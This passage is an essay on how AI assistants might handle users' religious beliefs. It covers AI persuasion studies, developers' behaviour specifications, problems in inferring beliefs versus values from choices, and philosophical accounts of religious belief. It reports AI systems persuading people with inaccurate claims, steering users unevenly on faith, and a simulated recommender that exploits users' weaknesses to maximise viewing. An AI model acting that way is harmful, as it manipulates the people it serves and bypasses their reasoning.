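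Believers may also suspect that a chatbot is biased against them. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* tested conversations about economic misconceptions and found that a model was less persuasive when people thought it was politically biased. A reputation for secular bias could have the same effect.

The experiments also changed people's conclusions, whereas Dai hoped to improve their methods of reaching them. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) found no lasting improvement in people's own ability to recognise misinformation. Someone who drops false beliefs when an AI refutes them, but gets no better at spotting new ones, has mostly become more dependent on the AI.

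That dependence is safe only if what the AI tells people is true. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) reports three studies in which models argued for and against conspiracy theories, and it found that they could effectively persuade people to believe the theories. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with 6,923 people, mostly about British policy. AI systems were more persuasive than elite debaters who had chosen the issues and researched them for about eight hours. The number of factual claims in a conversation strongly predicted how persuasive it was, but inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and people could hardly tell when a persuader was wrong.

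We should therefore read *Just the Facts* as showing that people respond to what looks like evidence. That is a reason to give them good evidence, but also not to treat a changed mind as a sign that the AI was right. A believer who changes their mind after an AI makes 37 factual claims in 15 minutes has had little chance to check them.

Hackenburg and colleagues also found that when they limited the AI to messages of human length at human typing speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. An assistant discussing someone's religion could follow the same limits and give her time to look things up or ask her priest.

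After five to ten months, the AI's average effect had also fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of the human persuaders was too small to detect. Conspiracy beliefs had stayed lower for two months, but those are a different kind of belief and the follow-up was shorter. One conversation is therefore unlikely to change anyone's beliefs permanently. An assistant that people consult every day could keep renewing its influence, but no experiment has tested this over ten years.

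### What developers ask of their models

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish documents on how their models should behave, and their general rules on honesty and disputed questions cover most of what a believer might ask. The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude says that Claude should be even-handed, like a judge or a civil servant. Claude should offer balanced information and generally not volunteer an opinion where informed people disagree because their values differ or the evidence is ambiguous. When the evidence is clear, it should say so plainly, even if this is unwelcome. It can explain what a religious teaching means to believers without endorsing the teaching, and it must not influence people in ways that bypass their reason.

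The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec have similar rules. Models should not pursue their own agenda by steering users. On questions with several serious answers, they should describe the main views fairly, with particular attention to those that reliable sources support.

Both documents are closest to the fourth answer, though for everyday requests, such as booking the trip to Lourdes, they lead to much the same behaviour as the third. If the sick woman asks whether the water works, the assistant should tell her how few cures people have reported. If she asks what Mary said to Bernadette, it should tell her what Catholics believe, without lecturing her about whether it happened.

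Models don't necessarily follow these documents. *When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith* (2026) reports persistent asymmetries in the guidance AI systems give about faith. A model that encouraged people to join one religion more warmly than to join another would be steering them, even if the company hadn't planned it.

Even if an assistant followed the rules perfectly, part of Dai's worry would remain. A devout woman might spend thirty years asking only questions that take her religion for granted, and get expert help each time. Nobody would have deceived her, but she might never have heard a good objection. The same could happen to an atheist who only asks for help arguing with his Catholic sister. An assistant could ask each of them once whether they would like to hear the best case against their view and, if they decline, not raise it again unless they do.

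## Can a learner tell a false belief from a value?

A system has to tell what a person believes from what she values if it is to correct a belief first, keep the parts of a preference that survive correction, or help her revise her own beliefs. But a system that learns from choices may be unable to make this distinction. It mostly doesn't need to if it honours her request as it stands.

### Two explanations of one booking

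The sick woman's trip to Lourdes is worth 25 to her: a 0.3 chance of a cure worth 100, plus company worth 10, less costs of 15. Now imagine a second woman who expects no cure but loves the company, which she values at 40. Her trip is worth 40 − 15 = 25 too. Both women book the same journey, and both would cancel if the cost rose above 40. In fact, an assistant would see the same behaviour from anyone for whom

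probability of a cure × worth of a cure + worth of the company = 40

The learner can infer the trip's total worth to a woman from what she will give up for it, but not how much of that total comes from her belief and how much from her values. The difference matters once someone corrects the belief, because the trip is then worth −5 to the first woman and still worth 25 to the second.

Other choices can help if they change one thing at a time. Suppose the same friends plan a weekend of singing in a town with no shrine, also at a cost of 15. The first woman stays at home and the second goes. This choice distinguishes the two women because it offers the company without the water. No similar choice can be offered to the pilgrim at the grotto, because being near Mary can't be separated from Mary herself.

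### Means mistaken for ends

Suppose the assistant correctly records how much the first woman values company, but records the bath as worth 30 in itself, when she wants it only because she thinks it might cure her. As long as her beliefs stay the same, it will predict her bookings perfectly. Then a hospital offers a treatment that she thinks has an even chance of curing her, which makes it worth 0.5 × 100 = 50 to her. The assistant has no record that she values a cure, so it gives the treatment no value and recommends the bath. With a large budget, it might book her six baths a year and count them as worth 180, though even a certain cure is worth only 100 to her.

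Gorman and Armstrong (2022) warn in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* that a system learning from behaviour may mistake people's irrationalities for values and optimise for them. They cite an experiment on web links in which people sometimes clicked because they were having trouble finding what they wanted. A system that treated clicks as the goal would make the site harder to use.

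A learner can also make the opposite mistake and treat an end as a means. For example, an assistant might suggest a hospital to a healthy man who wants to pray for its own sake, because it assumes he is praying for a cure.

### Watching for longer

We might hope that a system could sort this out by observing someone for long enough. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that observation alone isn't enough. They suppose that a system already knows a person's policy, meaning what she would do in every situation, and also knows exactly how her surroundings work. It then tries to explain the policy with two things. One is a reward function, which scores what she wants. The other is a planner, which covers everything that leads from her wants to her actions, including her reasoning and biases, and for our purposes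 her false beliefs:

planner (reward function) = policy

Their first theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. The proof is short, because we can always choose a planner that produces the policy whatever the reward function is. So the hypotheses that the sick woman wants to be well, wants to be ill, or wants nothing at all each fit everything she will ever do.

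Scientists often choose between theories that fit equally well by preferring the simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation, and they find three absurd explanations that are about as short as any can be:

- She wants nothing, and would act this way whatever she wanted.
- At every moment she wants to do exactly what she is doing, and she always succeeds.
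- At every moment she wants to avoid doing exactly what she is doing, and she always fails.

Each requires little more than a description of her behaviour. A sensible explanation has to add a lot of detail about how her mind goes wrong. In one experiment on anchoring, for instance, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seems to have been stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of someone's biases would have to include facts like that. A fourth explanation takes the sensible one and reverses both her wants and her planner. It is about as simple as the sensible one, so favouring simpler explanations can't even show whether she wants to be well or ill.

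Some of this is less certain than the first theorem. The length of a program depends on the computer language, and Armstrong and Mindermann have to assume a "reasonable" one. They also give arguments, but no proof, for their conjecture that sensible explanations are longer. The theorem about fit doesn't depend on either point. Listening to her doesn't solve the system's problem either, because speaking is also behaviour. "I want to get better" is evidence of what she wants only if we assume she usually means what she says.

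Armstrong and Mindermann call assumptions like this normative assumptions. People share many of them, so nearly everyone who watched Ben pick up the anchovies would reach the same conclusion. Gorman and Armstrong's example is that someone red in the face and shouting insults is probably angry and not enjoying it. They think a full list would be prohibitively complex to write by hand, and that programmers may add some assumptions without noticing when they correct errors that look obvious to them.

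People agree much less about whether prayer is a mistake than they do about tinned fish. A secular developer may think that a woman who prays for two hours a day is obviously acting on a mistake, and a nun may think the same of the developer for never praying. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. They conclude that any division of behaviour into wants and errors partly reflects the culture of whoever made it. More data on how believers behave would not remove that influence.

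### When the worth of something depends on the facts

A well-known theorem by the statistician Leonard Savage appears to solve the problem. Savage proved that if a person's choices satisfy certain conditions, we can represent those choices with a probability for each way the world might be and a value for each outcome. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, point out that one of these conditions is state independence, which means that how much the person likes an outcome doesn't depend on which way the world is.

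Religious preferences often break this condition. Singing a hymn at the grotto may be worth 50 to a pilgrim if Mary is listening and nothing if not. If the pilgrim thinks the probability that Mary is listening is 0.8, the hymn is worth 0.8 × 50 = 40 to her. A second pilgrim puts the probability at only 0.5 but values being heard at 80, so the hymn is worth 40 to him too. They will make the same sacrifices to sing it, though he doubts far more and wants much more to be heard. A bet on whether Mary is listening could reveal their different beliefs if money were worth the same to them either way, but nobody could ever settle it.

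Benavoli and colleagues don't assume state independence in their own work. Their system learns the overall worth of each action without dividing it into belief and taste. That may be enough to serve someone's present request. But if the system has learned only that a hymn is worth 40, it can't calculate what the hymn would be worth to someone who had stopped believing in Mary.

### Inferring beliefs and desires together

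We guess at one another's beliefs and desires all the time. The cognitive scientists Chris Baker, Rebecca Saxe and Joshua Tenenbaum modelled this as reasoning backwards from an action to the beliefs and desires that would have produced it. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) extended the approach to people who both hold false beliefs and give in to temptation.

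Their program starts with a large set of possible people, who differ in what they believe, what they like, how much they favour immediate pleasures and how randomly they act. It then uses Bayes' rule to find which of them best explains what it has seen:

probability of this kind of person, given the actions ∝ probability of the actions, given this kind of person × prior probability of this kind of person

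In one of their examples, a man takes a long route past a closed noodle shop to a vegetarian café. Perhaps he wanted noodles and didn't know the shop was closed, or perhaps he was avoiding the shorter route because it went past a doughnut shop. The program can't infer whether he likes noodles without also considering what he believed about the shop. His route is evidence that he likes noodles if he was confident the shop was open, but it is no evidence either way if he knew it was closed.

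Evans and colleagues showed this episode to 40 people, without telling them what the man liked or knew, and asked them to explain his behaviour. Another 31 people saw a man end up at a doughnut shop that wasn't the nearest one. The researchers grouped the explanations by kind and compared them with the program's calculations. In both episodes, the same three kinds of explanation ranked highest for people and for the program, and explanations based on false beliefs or simple preferences ranked above any that involved temptation.

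In a further experiment, an agent ate at a doughnut chain twice and at the vegetarian café once. The program gave a probability of 0.59 that he preferred the café, because it could explain the doughnut visits as lapses. Of 50 people asked, 54% agreed that he preferred the café, with a margin of error of 7 points, so opinion may have been evenly divided. The result is still a reason not to assume that people most value whatever they choose most often.

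The program avoids Armstrong and Mindermann's result by considering only people who don't want to go hungry and who reason in one of a few familiar ways. These restrictions are normative assumptions, and they are sensible when the choice is about lunch. Evans and colleagues also had to judge the program by whether it agreed with human intuition, and they call finding another standard a priority for further work. If they had asked people about a pilgrim's choices instead, Catholics and atheists might have given the program very different judgments to match.

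### Changing what people know

A system can learn more if it sees what someone chooses as her information changes. Suppose the assistant knows the sick woman's estimate of a cure, and watches it change as she reads about Lourdes. With costs of 15, she is willing to go as long as her estimate is above 0.05. When fares rise and the trip costs 30, she will go only if it is above 0.2. At each of these points, the trip is worth exactly what it costs:

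0.05 × worth of a cure + worth of the company = 15

0.2 × worth of a cure + worth of the company = 30

Subtracting the first line from the second gives 0.15 × worth of a cure = 15, so a cure is worth 100 to her and the company is worth 10. The woman who values the company at 40 would go at either price, whatever she read.

*Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) supports this approach with a statistical analysis of yes-or-no decisions, in which a system tries to learn how a person weighs one kind of mistake against another. It shows that preferences are easier to identify when the decisions are more uncertain, and that they can be identified even when people don't decide optimally. A doctor who always knew which patients were ill would never have to risk treating a healthy one or missing a sick one, so her decisions wouldn't show which mistake she thought was worse.

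In the Lourdes calculation, though, the assistant had to know the woman's estimate. If she reads the record of cures and still goes, it may be because she loves the company or because she doesn't trust the record. Her estimate may also depend on what she wants. Kazeev and Phan cite research showing that people treat ideologically convenient claims as more probable, and someone who is ill has a strong motive to believe in a cure. Her 0.3 may therefore partly reflect hope, in which case a system would be wrong to treat it purely as a measure of belief.

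The method is even less useful for the belief that Mary hears prayers. No series of facts would gradually lower a pilgrim's confidence from 0.9 to 0.2, so an assistant would have no such change to observe. It would also be wrong to weaken someone's faith just to measure what else she cares about.

### Asking what she would want

The assistant could ask, "Would you still go if the water couldn't cure you?" The first woman would probably say no and the second yes. Asking takes a few seconds and is probably the best method available for many everyday preferences.

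Kazeev and Phan object that such questions work only if the person's existing beliefs don't distort the answer. Someone who imagines that one of her beliefs is false will usually keep the rest. A devout woman asked to suppose that the water has no power may still believe that Mary listens at the grotto, and say she would go anyway. The assistant might then record that her preference doesn't depend on a religious belief, even though she gave up only one such belief and relied on another.

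Asking about God's existence is harder. A believer who thinks nothing would matter without God may say that she wouldn't want anything if God didn't exist. But people who lose their faith generally still want to eat and still want their children to be happy. Her answer reflects her theory of life without God, which is part of what we asked her to suppose false. Similarly, an atheist who tries to imagine wanting what a Catholic wants may say that she would pray all day if Catholicism were true, but very few Catholics do that.

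Questions about a single belief close to a person's experience are therefore more reliable. The sick woman has probably taken medicines that didn't work, so she knows how she reacts when a cure fails, but she may never have spent a day without believing in God. An assistant could compare her answers with what former believers report, though people who leave a religion may have cared about different things from those who stay.

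### What language models do with false beliefs

Chatbots learn about people mostly from what they write. When someone states a false belief, a model should be able to recognise that she holds it. In *Belief in the Machine*, Suzgun, Gur and colleagues (2024) argue that researchers had overlooked this basic ability in favour of more complex ones. In one of their tests, a user writes "I believe that" followed by a claim, then asks whether she believes it. The correct answer is yes, whether or not the claim is true.

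The team later tested 24 models on 13,000 questions. According to Nature Asia's *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025), models released since May 2024 were on average 34.3% less likely to acknowledge a user's false belief than a true one, compared with 38.6% for older models. Models often corrected the user instead of answering. James Zou, who led the research, gives an example in Stanford's *Why AI still struggles to tell fact from belief* (2025). If he tells ChatGPT that he believes we use only 10% of our brains, then asks what fraction he believes we use, it replies that the 10% figure is a myth.

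When the question was about somebody else's belief, the newer models' accuracy fell by only 1.6%. They could evidently keep track of another person's false belief, so their trouble with users' false beliefs may come mainly from a habit of correcting users.

A retest supports this conclusion. *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It* (2026) gave the first-person test to ten open-weight models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 3.5 families, replacing "believe" with other expressions, such as "am certain", "was told" and "seriously doubt". Depending on the expression, average accuracy ranged from 50 points higher on factual claims to 14 points higher on false ones. The advantage on factual claims disappeared or reversed with negative expressions, such as "don't believe". These models' difficulty with false beliefs therefore varies with wording, and a small change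 could alter how an assistant interprets what someone says they believe. None of the ten has more than 70 billion parameters, and stronger models may do better.

Stronger models do better on another test of belief tracking. *Frontier models still lag behind humans at robust belief*, a LessWrong post, reports scores on a test that gives credit only when a model answers every version of a question correctly. GPT-4 scored 12.3 in 2023, while GPT-5.5 scored 67.4 and people scored 87.5. The remaining errors included some on questions that required a model to list everyone who knew something.

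These tests can't show how a model would treat faith. The first-person test scores each claim as factual or false, and nobody could score "Mary hears my prayers" without taking a side. A model that often corrects users might correct a devout user too. Or it might treat religion as an exception and never record that a practical decision, such as stopping a medicine, depends on a belief about God.

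Better knowledge of people's mistakes would also be dangerous in a system with the wrong goal. Gorman and Armstrong simulated a service that recommends one video a day, chosen from 1,000. Each of its 150 users had preferences and weaknesses, such as a susceptibility to cliffhangers. When the system was given both and designed only to get its videos watched to the end, users finished about 77% of them but were worse off than if they had done something else, with an average score of −2.4. When the system was designed to choose the videos users would most enjoy, they finished about 46% and were better off, with an average score of about +3.

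The exact figures depend on formulas that Gorman and Armstrong chose, but it's easy to imagine a travel company whose assistant knows which customers are desperate for a cure. Gorman and Armstrong conclude that it is safer for a system to learn values directly than to learn people's biases and infer their values from them. Yet a system has to know people's beliefs to correct them, so anyone who wants correction has to accept some of this risk.

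### When beliefs and values don't come apart

All these methods assume that beliefs can be separated from values. Early critics of CEV doubted this, arguing that most human goals contain further beliefs when examined closely. A man wants a church funeral because he believes it honours his father, and he wants to honour his father because of what he believes about families and the dead. If a system keeps removing beliefs, it may end up with hunger, fear and other drives that we share with animals, rather than what he meant by his values.

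One critic gave the example of the man who wrote *Time Cube*, a website claiming that each day is really four days happening at once. He seemed to have built his identity around the theory. If he stopped believing it, there might be no single correct account of what he would want. The critic thought that most people have some values that don't depend on their beliefs, and that in many cases these values can be separated from beliefs clearly enough for a system to help them.

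A common reply is that the division between beliefs and values belongs to the model we use to describe a person, not to the person himself, so a system constructs his preferences rather than discovering them. *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"* argues that human values appear only at a certain level of description, more abstract than biology and less abstract than population statistics. A system trained only to predict behaviour will tend towards a lower level, where there may be nothing we would recognise as a value. The discussion below it uses health as an example. Two people may look after their bodies in the same way today, but if technology allowed it, one would replace his organs with machines and the other would refuse. Whether a system describes them as wanting "health" or as wanting to keep their present bodies makes no difference until the technology exists.

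A sceptic in the same discussion objected that people have different brains and still learn the values of foreigners reasonably well. That is true, and it suggests a system could do well enough in ordinary life, although foreigners can usually tell us when we have misunderstood them.

The pilgrim at the grotto may want to be near Mary, to feel that she isn't alone, or to belong to her church. Any of these desires could explain everything she has done so far. They would lead her to act differently only if she stopped believing. She would then have no reason to return if she had wanted to be near Mary, but either of the other two desires might still give her one. Evidence from her life as a believer may therefore not be enough to tell which desire she has. She can't settle the question for us either, as the foreigner could, because she will be judging as a believer.

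A cautious system could keep several descriptions of a person and act on a correction only where they all agree. It would give Ben his tuna and tell the sick woman the facts about the water, but its descriptions would disagree about what the pilgrim would want without Mary.

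## Are religious statements meant to be true?

If pilgrims at Lourdes wash in the water only as a symbolic gesture, an AI system has no belief to correct. Several philosophers think that much of religion is symbolic in the same way, including sentences that look like statements of fact, such as "God loves us". If they are right, learning more facts gives a believer no reason to stop saying such sentences, and an AI system that checks such sentences against the evidence has misinterpreted them.

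### Religion without assertion

R. B. Braithwaite, a philosopher of science, gave a well-known version of this view in his 1955 lecture *An Empiricist's View of the Nature of Religious Belief*. He thought that a Christian who says God is love is declaring that she intends to live a loving life. A Buddhist might have the same intention but would connect it with different stories. Neither has to believe the stories. Braithwaite pointed out that *The Pilgrim's Progress* had enormous influence on English Christianity, though its readers know that John Bunyan made it up. On this account, evidence that a gospel story never happened would give the Christian no reason to be less loving, so an AI system learning her values should preserve her way of life and the stories that sustain it.

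D. Z. Phillips drew on the later work of Wittgenstein, who thought that we find out what words mean by looking at how people use them. Wittgenstein noticed that some peoples pray for rain when the rainy season is coming, and not in the dry months when they would most need a way of producing it. In *The Concept of Prayer* (1965), Phillips discusses parents who pray for a sick child. If their prayer is deeply religious, he thinks, they aren't trying to influence God. They are expressing how much they want the child to live, and asking for the strength to go on if it dies. A learner should therefore preserve the praying itself, and not treat it as a poor method of healing to be replaced with a better one. (It should also find them a doctor, because they want that too.)

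Phillips considers parents superstitious if they expect prayer to improve the child's chances. That may be a fair criticism, but a system that learns from people will also learn from those parents, and it can't assume that they mean by prayer what Phillips thinks they should.

Religious fictionalists, such as Robin Le Poidevin in *Arguing for Atheism* (1996), treat religion as a kind of make-believe. "God made the world" describes something, but a fictionalist who says it in church is speaking within a story, as we do when we say that Sherlock Holmes lived in Baker Street. She immerses herself in the story because it improves her life or her character. A learner should preserve that immersion by not reminding her during the service that it is a story, which she already knows. If she asks about the history of the gospels outside the service, it can answer her as it would anyone else.

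Daniel Howard-Snyder argues in *Propositional Faith* (2013) that people can have faith without belief. In an example he borrows from William Alston, the captain of a defending football team doesn't know what the other side will do next, so he assumes the most likely play and positions his team for it, without believing that it will happen. Someone in serious doubt can likewise live on the assumption that God exists, if she thinks it would be good for God to exist and keeps going despite setbacks. An AI system learning her values should preserve this commitment and shouldn't take her doubts as a sign that she has lost interest.

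But Howard-Snyder's believer still cares about the facts. The captain wants his guess to be right, and will move his players if he sees that it is wrong. Howard-Snyder thinks faith is compatible with doubt but not with disbelief, so his believer, unlike Braithwaite's, would have a reason to stop if she learned there is no God.

Some people are certainly religious in the ways these accounts describe. *Religion for Rationalists*, an essay from the LessWrong community by an atheist who practises Zen Buddhism, recommends religion for its meaning, community and guidance. Its author chants, bows and makes offerings at altars, but doesn't believe in anything supernatural. He grants that most forms of Christianity and Islam expect people to hold certain beliefs. One critic replied that people who spend their time among believers will feel strong pressure to share their false beliefs, whatever the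 official rules say. The author denies that this happens in his own group. An assistant could book his retreats without finding any supernatural belief to correct, but it would be rash to assume the same of every Catholic.

### Two attitudes to one claim

In *Religious Credence is not Factual Belief*, Van Leeuwen (2014) offers a psychological theory that applies to far more people. He accepts that most religions make claims about the world, but he thinks people's attitude to those claims is usually different from ordinary belief. In an article carried by WGBH (2014), the psychologist Tania Lombrozo illustrates his distinction with a man called Devon, who factually believes that humans evolved more than 100,000 years ago and religiously believes that they were created less than 10,000 years ago.

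Van Leeuwen gives three criteria for factual belief:

- It guides what people do in every setting where it is relevant. In one experiment, an adult on a pretend picnic really bit into a Playdough "cookie". The children were surprised, because they had known all along that it was Playdough.
- It fills in the background for other kinds of thinking. If you imagine Michelangelo's *David* falling off a boat, you will probably imagine it sinking, because you believe that marble sinks. But imagining this won't make you believe that the statue is in the sea.
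- It tends to disappear when evidence contradicts it, whether or not the person wants it to.

He thinks that "religious credences" generally lack these properties and have three others. People feel that acting on a credence is virtuous, they freely invent further details, and they may give it up when they lose respect for a special authority, such as a guru.

Some of Van Leeuwen's best evidence comes from anthropology. Rita Astuti and Paul Harris asked the Vezo people of Madagascar whether a dead person could see or think. People were more likely to say yes after hearing a story about a ritual than after a plain description of a corpse. The Itza' Maya say that some humans turn into animals, but they don't worry that the pork they are eating might be a person. Van Leeuwen also notes that people who expected computers to fail on 1 January 2000 dropped the idea when nothing much happened, whereas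 members of doomsday cults may become more committed after a failed prophecy.

Other parts of Van Leeuwen's evidence are weaker. In research on people leaving cults, a conflict of values, such as a guru's immoral conduct, set off the last stage of doubt in 71% of cases. Van Leeuwen takes this to mean that the members hadn't held their beliefs because of evidence. But if they had believed things on the guru's word, learning of his immoral conduct gave them a reason to doubt it. Van Leeuwen himself cites an experiment in which children paid less attention to a speaker who had been wrong before, and he counts that as responding to evidence. He also relies on a finding that looking at a picture of Rodin's *Thinker* reduces reported religious belief, but Sanchez and colleagues failed to reproduce it in 2017.

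There are clear exceptions. A splinter group in Papua New Guinea held elaborate rituals that were supposed to bring back its members' ancestors, and disbanded when the ancestors didn't come. Van Leeuwen suggests that hunger may have contributed. He adds that religious beliefs that can be refuted tend to die out, which would explain why most of the ones we see can't be. This is plausible for old religions, but an AI system will also deal with followers of new ones.

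### "Think" and "believe"

If religious and factual belief are different attitudes, people may mark the difference in how they speak. Larisa Heiphetz and colleagues found that Americans tend to say that someone "thinks" George Washington was the first president but "believes" Jesus turned water into wine. Van Leeuwen, Weisman and Luhrmann (2021), in *To Believe Is Not to Think*, tested for the same pattern in the United States, Ghana, Thailand, China and Vanuatu, using the closest pair of verbs in each local language.

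In their first study, 344 people chose one of the two verbs to complete each of 25 sentences. In the second, 388 people filled the gap however they liked. In every country, people used "believe" or its counterpart more often for religious claims than for ordinary facts. They didn't use it more for little-known facts than for famous ones, so the word doesn't seem to mean only that someone is unsure.

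The third study, with 328 people, kept the claim the same and changed the story around it. Kerry refuses aspirin for her headaches because her medical school teaches that water cures them and aspirin doesn't. Terry refuses it because her church teaches that prayer cures illness and medicine doesn't. Participants chose whether each woman "thinks" or "believes" that aspirin is not a cure. They still favoured "believes" for Terry, though the estimated effect was half as large as in the first study. The rural Ghanaian sample showed no significant difference. Van Leeuwen and colleagues suggest that this may be a quirk of the experiment, or that many people in Ghana hold religious ideas in a more matter-of-fact way.

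Something similar happens outside religion. In *Evidence for multiple kinds of belief in theory of mind*, Vesga, Van Leeuwen and Lombrozo report three studies with 1,843 American adults. The studies contrast Jane, who expects a Republican to win the next election because of her research, with Jack, who expects it because of his political identity. The results suggest that people treat these as different kinds of belief, even when their content and certainty are the same. People more readily describe a belief like Jane's with a probability, and a belief like Jack's as something he decided to hold.

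These studies are all about how people describe one another's minds, so they support Van Leeuwen's theory only indirectly. People may also say "believe" in religious contexts out of habit, since Christians have recited creeds beginning "I believe" for centuries. Whatever verb we use for Terry's attitude, it leads her to refuse aspirin and so affects her headaches. An assistant that treated her refusal as a mere gesture would be mistaken.

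### Believers who mean it

The philosopher Neil Levy rejects the distinction. In *Religious beliefs are factual beliefs*, he surveys evidence that beliefs about non-religious facts also depend on context, and that supernatural beliefs often guide behaviour outside religious settings. He compares a believer to a physicist who sincerely accepts a strange theory but slips back into everyday intuitions when she isn't concentrating. In *Two Paradigms for Religious Representation*, Van Leeuwen replies that believers are more like children in a playground, who can be absorbed in a game without ever losing track of what is real.

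Maarten Boudry and Jerry Coyne argue in *Disbelief in Belief* (2016) that most religious people believe what they profess. They say that resistance to evidence is typical of irrational beliefs in general, and is a sign that people hold a belief as fact. A cult member who explains why the world didn't end when predicted is trying to reconcile her belief with what happened, which she wouldn't need to do if she knew the story was invented.

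Critics disagree about whether Van Leeuwen is defending religion or attacking it. In *Tonia Lombrozo at NPR* (2014), a post on his blog Why Evolution Is True, Coyne accused Van Leeuwen of trying to prop up religion. In *A Failed Reactivation of Enlightenment Criticism of Religion by Van Leeuwen*, Szocik treats Van Leeuwen's later book, *Religion as Make-Believe*, as an attack on religion. Szocik thinks religious and factual beliefs differ in what they are about, not in the attitude people take to them.

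Martyrs seem to be a problem for the theory, because they die for their religions. Van Leeuwen answers that this shows how unusual their attitude is. If someone threatened to kill him unless he denied that leaves grow on plants, he would deny it. This answer works for people who die rather than renounce a creed, but less well for Jack, the Jehovah's Witness who refuses blood. Nobody is asking Jack to renounce anything. He refuses because he thinks he would lose eternal life if he had a transfusion, much as someone might refuse a drink he thought was poisoned.

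Both kinds of believer probably exist, as do mixtures of the two. The review *Religion as Make-Believe* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews points out that Van Leeuwen has no systematic evidence about how common each kind is. A system therefore can't assume a new user is one or the other.

### What religions used to claim

Yudkowsky thinks the evidence had already gone against believers when they invented the idea that religion can't be disproved. In *Religion's Claim to be Non-Disprovable* (2007), he retells the story of Elijah, who challenged the priests of Baal to see whose god would set fire to a sacrifice. Elijah expected a result, as did the archaeologists who searched for Noah's Ark. Scripture once served as history, law and science as well as moral teaching, and Yudkowsky argues that people began to call religion purely ethical only after better institutions had taken over everything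 else. He thinks the ethics is open to challenge too, since the Bible permits slavery.

One reader objected that lawyers gave up trial by combat without giving up law, so religious people could drop their old claims and keep the essentials. Another replied that Christians still cite Moses and Paul as authorities, whereas lawyers don't cite the rules of duelling.

Yudkowsky is right that many religious claims were meant as fact, though figurative reading is older than he suggests. In the third century, the theologian Origen thought it silly to suppose that God had planted a garden in Eden like a farmer. But Origen didn't treat the resurrection as a figure of speech, and Yudkowsky says that most religious people today still hold factual beliefs of this kind. Yudkowsky's history gives a system good reason not to assume that a religious statement is merely symbolic, but it doesn't show what a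 particular person means. A woman may only like the story of Noah's flood, even if her grandmother firmly believed it happened.

Belief may also matter to people without being what led them to religion. The anthropologist Tanya Luhrmann, whom Coyne quotes in *Tanya Luhrmann* (Why Evolution Is True, 2013), says that belief is obviously important to Christians, but that secular Americans wrongly assume it "precedes action and explains choice". Someone might join a church for the company and later come to believe its teachings as fact.

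### A god as an abstract object

A religious claim might be meant as fact and turn out to be false, yet the god might survive as an idea. In the debate where Ruthenis compared a missing god to a missing cake, one participant suggested a comparison with inaccessible cardinals, infinite numbers so large that the usual axioms of mathematics can't prove they exist. Nobody expects to find one in the physical world, but set theorists study them anyway. Perhaps a god can similarly be a coherent idea that a person can reason about, talk to in imagination and consult when deciding what to do, so its absence from the physical world need not settle the matter as a cake's absence from the table does.

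The participant added that even a contradiction might not be fatal, because mathematicians can often find better axioms. This has happened with another kind of infinite number. In 1971 Kenneth Kunen proved that Reinhardt cardinals can't exist under the standard axioms, which include the axiom of choice. Some set theorists have since studied them without that axiom.

Another participant replied that people do leave their religions, and that they stop worshipping once they are convinced that the central claim is false. The first participant answered that this shows only that the god has come to matter less to them. People can stop worshipping something that exists, so the end of worship doesn't prove that there is nothing to worship. That is correct, but a system that learns human values has to identify what matters to people, and it evidently mattered to these people that the god was real.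 They may not be typical, because someone who quietly lost her belief and kept attending Mass would be easy to overlook.

Whether an abstract god is enough depends on what the person wants from it. Mathematicians want to reason about cardinal numbers, and they can do that without the numbers existing physically. A woman who asks herself what Mary would do can keep asking even if Mary is an abstract object. But the pilgrim at the grotto wants Mary to hear her, and an abstract object can't hear anyone.

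### Signs that someone holds a claim as fact

Van Leeuwen thinks that asking someone about her faith can mislead. The question tests her loyalty to it, so she will profess the belief whether or not it usually guides her. He compares asking to opening a refrigerator to see if the light is always on. An assistant may do better by noticing what she does when her faith isn't being tested.

What she does when the stakes are high is especially informative. Suppose the assistant is undecided about whether the woman bound for Lourdes holds "the water will cure me" as fact, and gives it a probability of 0.5. It thinks that 95% of people would affirm the sentence if asked, whichever attitude they had. Her saying so then tells it nothing. But suppose it also thinks that 20% of those who hold the claim as fact would cancel a hospital treatment before the trip, against only 1% of the others. If she cancels,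 the probability rises to

0.2 / (0.2 + 0.01) ≈ 0.95

If she keeps the appointment, the probability that she believes in the water falls only to 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.99) ≈ 0.45, because many believers would also go to hospital. The figures are invented, but they illustrate why a system shouldn't conclude from one cautious decision that someone's faith is only symbolic. To be good evidence of literal belief, an action also has to make sense mainly if the claim is true. Walking barefoot to a shrine is hard, but a person might do it to show devotion, whatever she expected to happen when she arrived.

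Another sign is whether she treats evidence as relevant. Stubbornness alone shows little, as Boudry and Coyne's argument implies. Suppose the assistant mentions how few cures people have reported. If she lowers her hopes, or argues that most cures go unreported, she is probably treating the claim as fact. If she says that nobody goes for the cures, she may not be.

The assistant could also consider whether the person would mind if the claim were false. The pilgrim at the grotto would mind, but Braithwaite's Christian wouldn't, because she never relied on its truth. It is better to ask about this gently than to announce that the claim is false and see how upset the person gets, because bluntness can offend even people who hold a belief loosely, just as an insult to a family tradition would.

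These signs can conflict, and a person may hold one religious claim as fact and another as a story. In some cases the assistant doesn't need to decide which attitude a person has. If the woman is about to stop a treatment that keeps her alive, it should tell her about the record of cures whatever her attitude seems to be. If she meant the water only as a gesture, she may find the information irrelevant, but it will do her little harm.

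## The argument from art

Some believers do hold religious claims as fact, but their practices could be worth keeping even if those claims are false. Novels are full of false sentences, and nobody thinks an AI system should correct a reader's love of them. The argument from art extends this tolerance to religion:

- A good extrapolation of human values would keep novels, myths and music.
- Their worth to us doesn't depend on believing their content.
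- Religious practice is like them in this respect.
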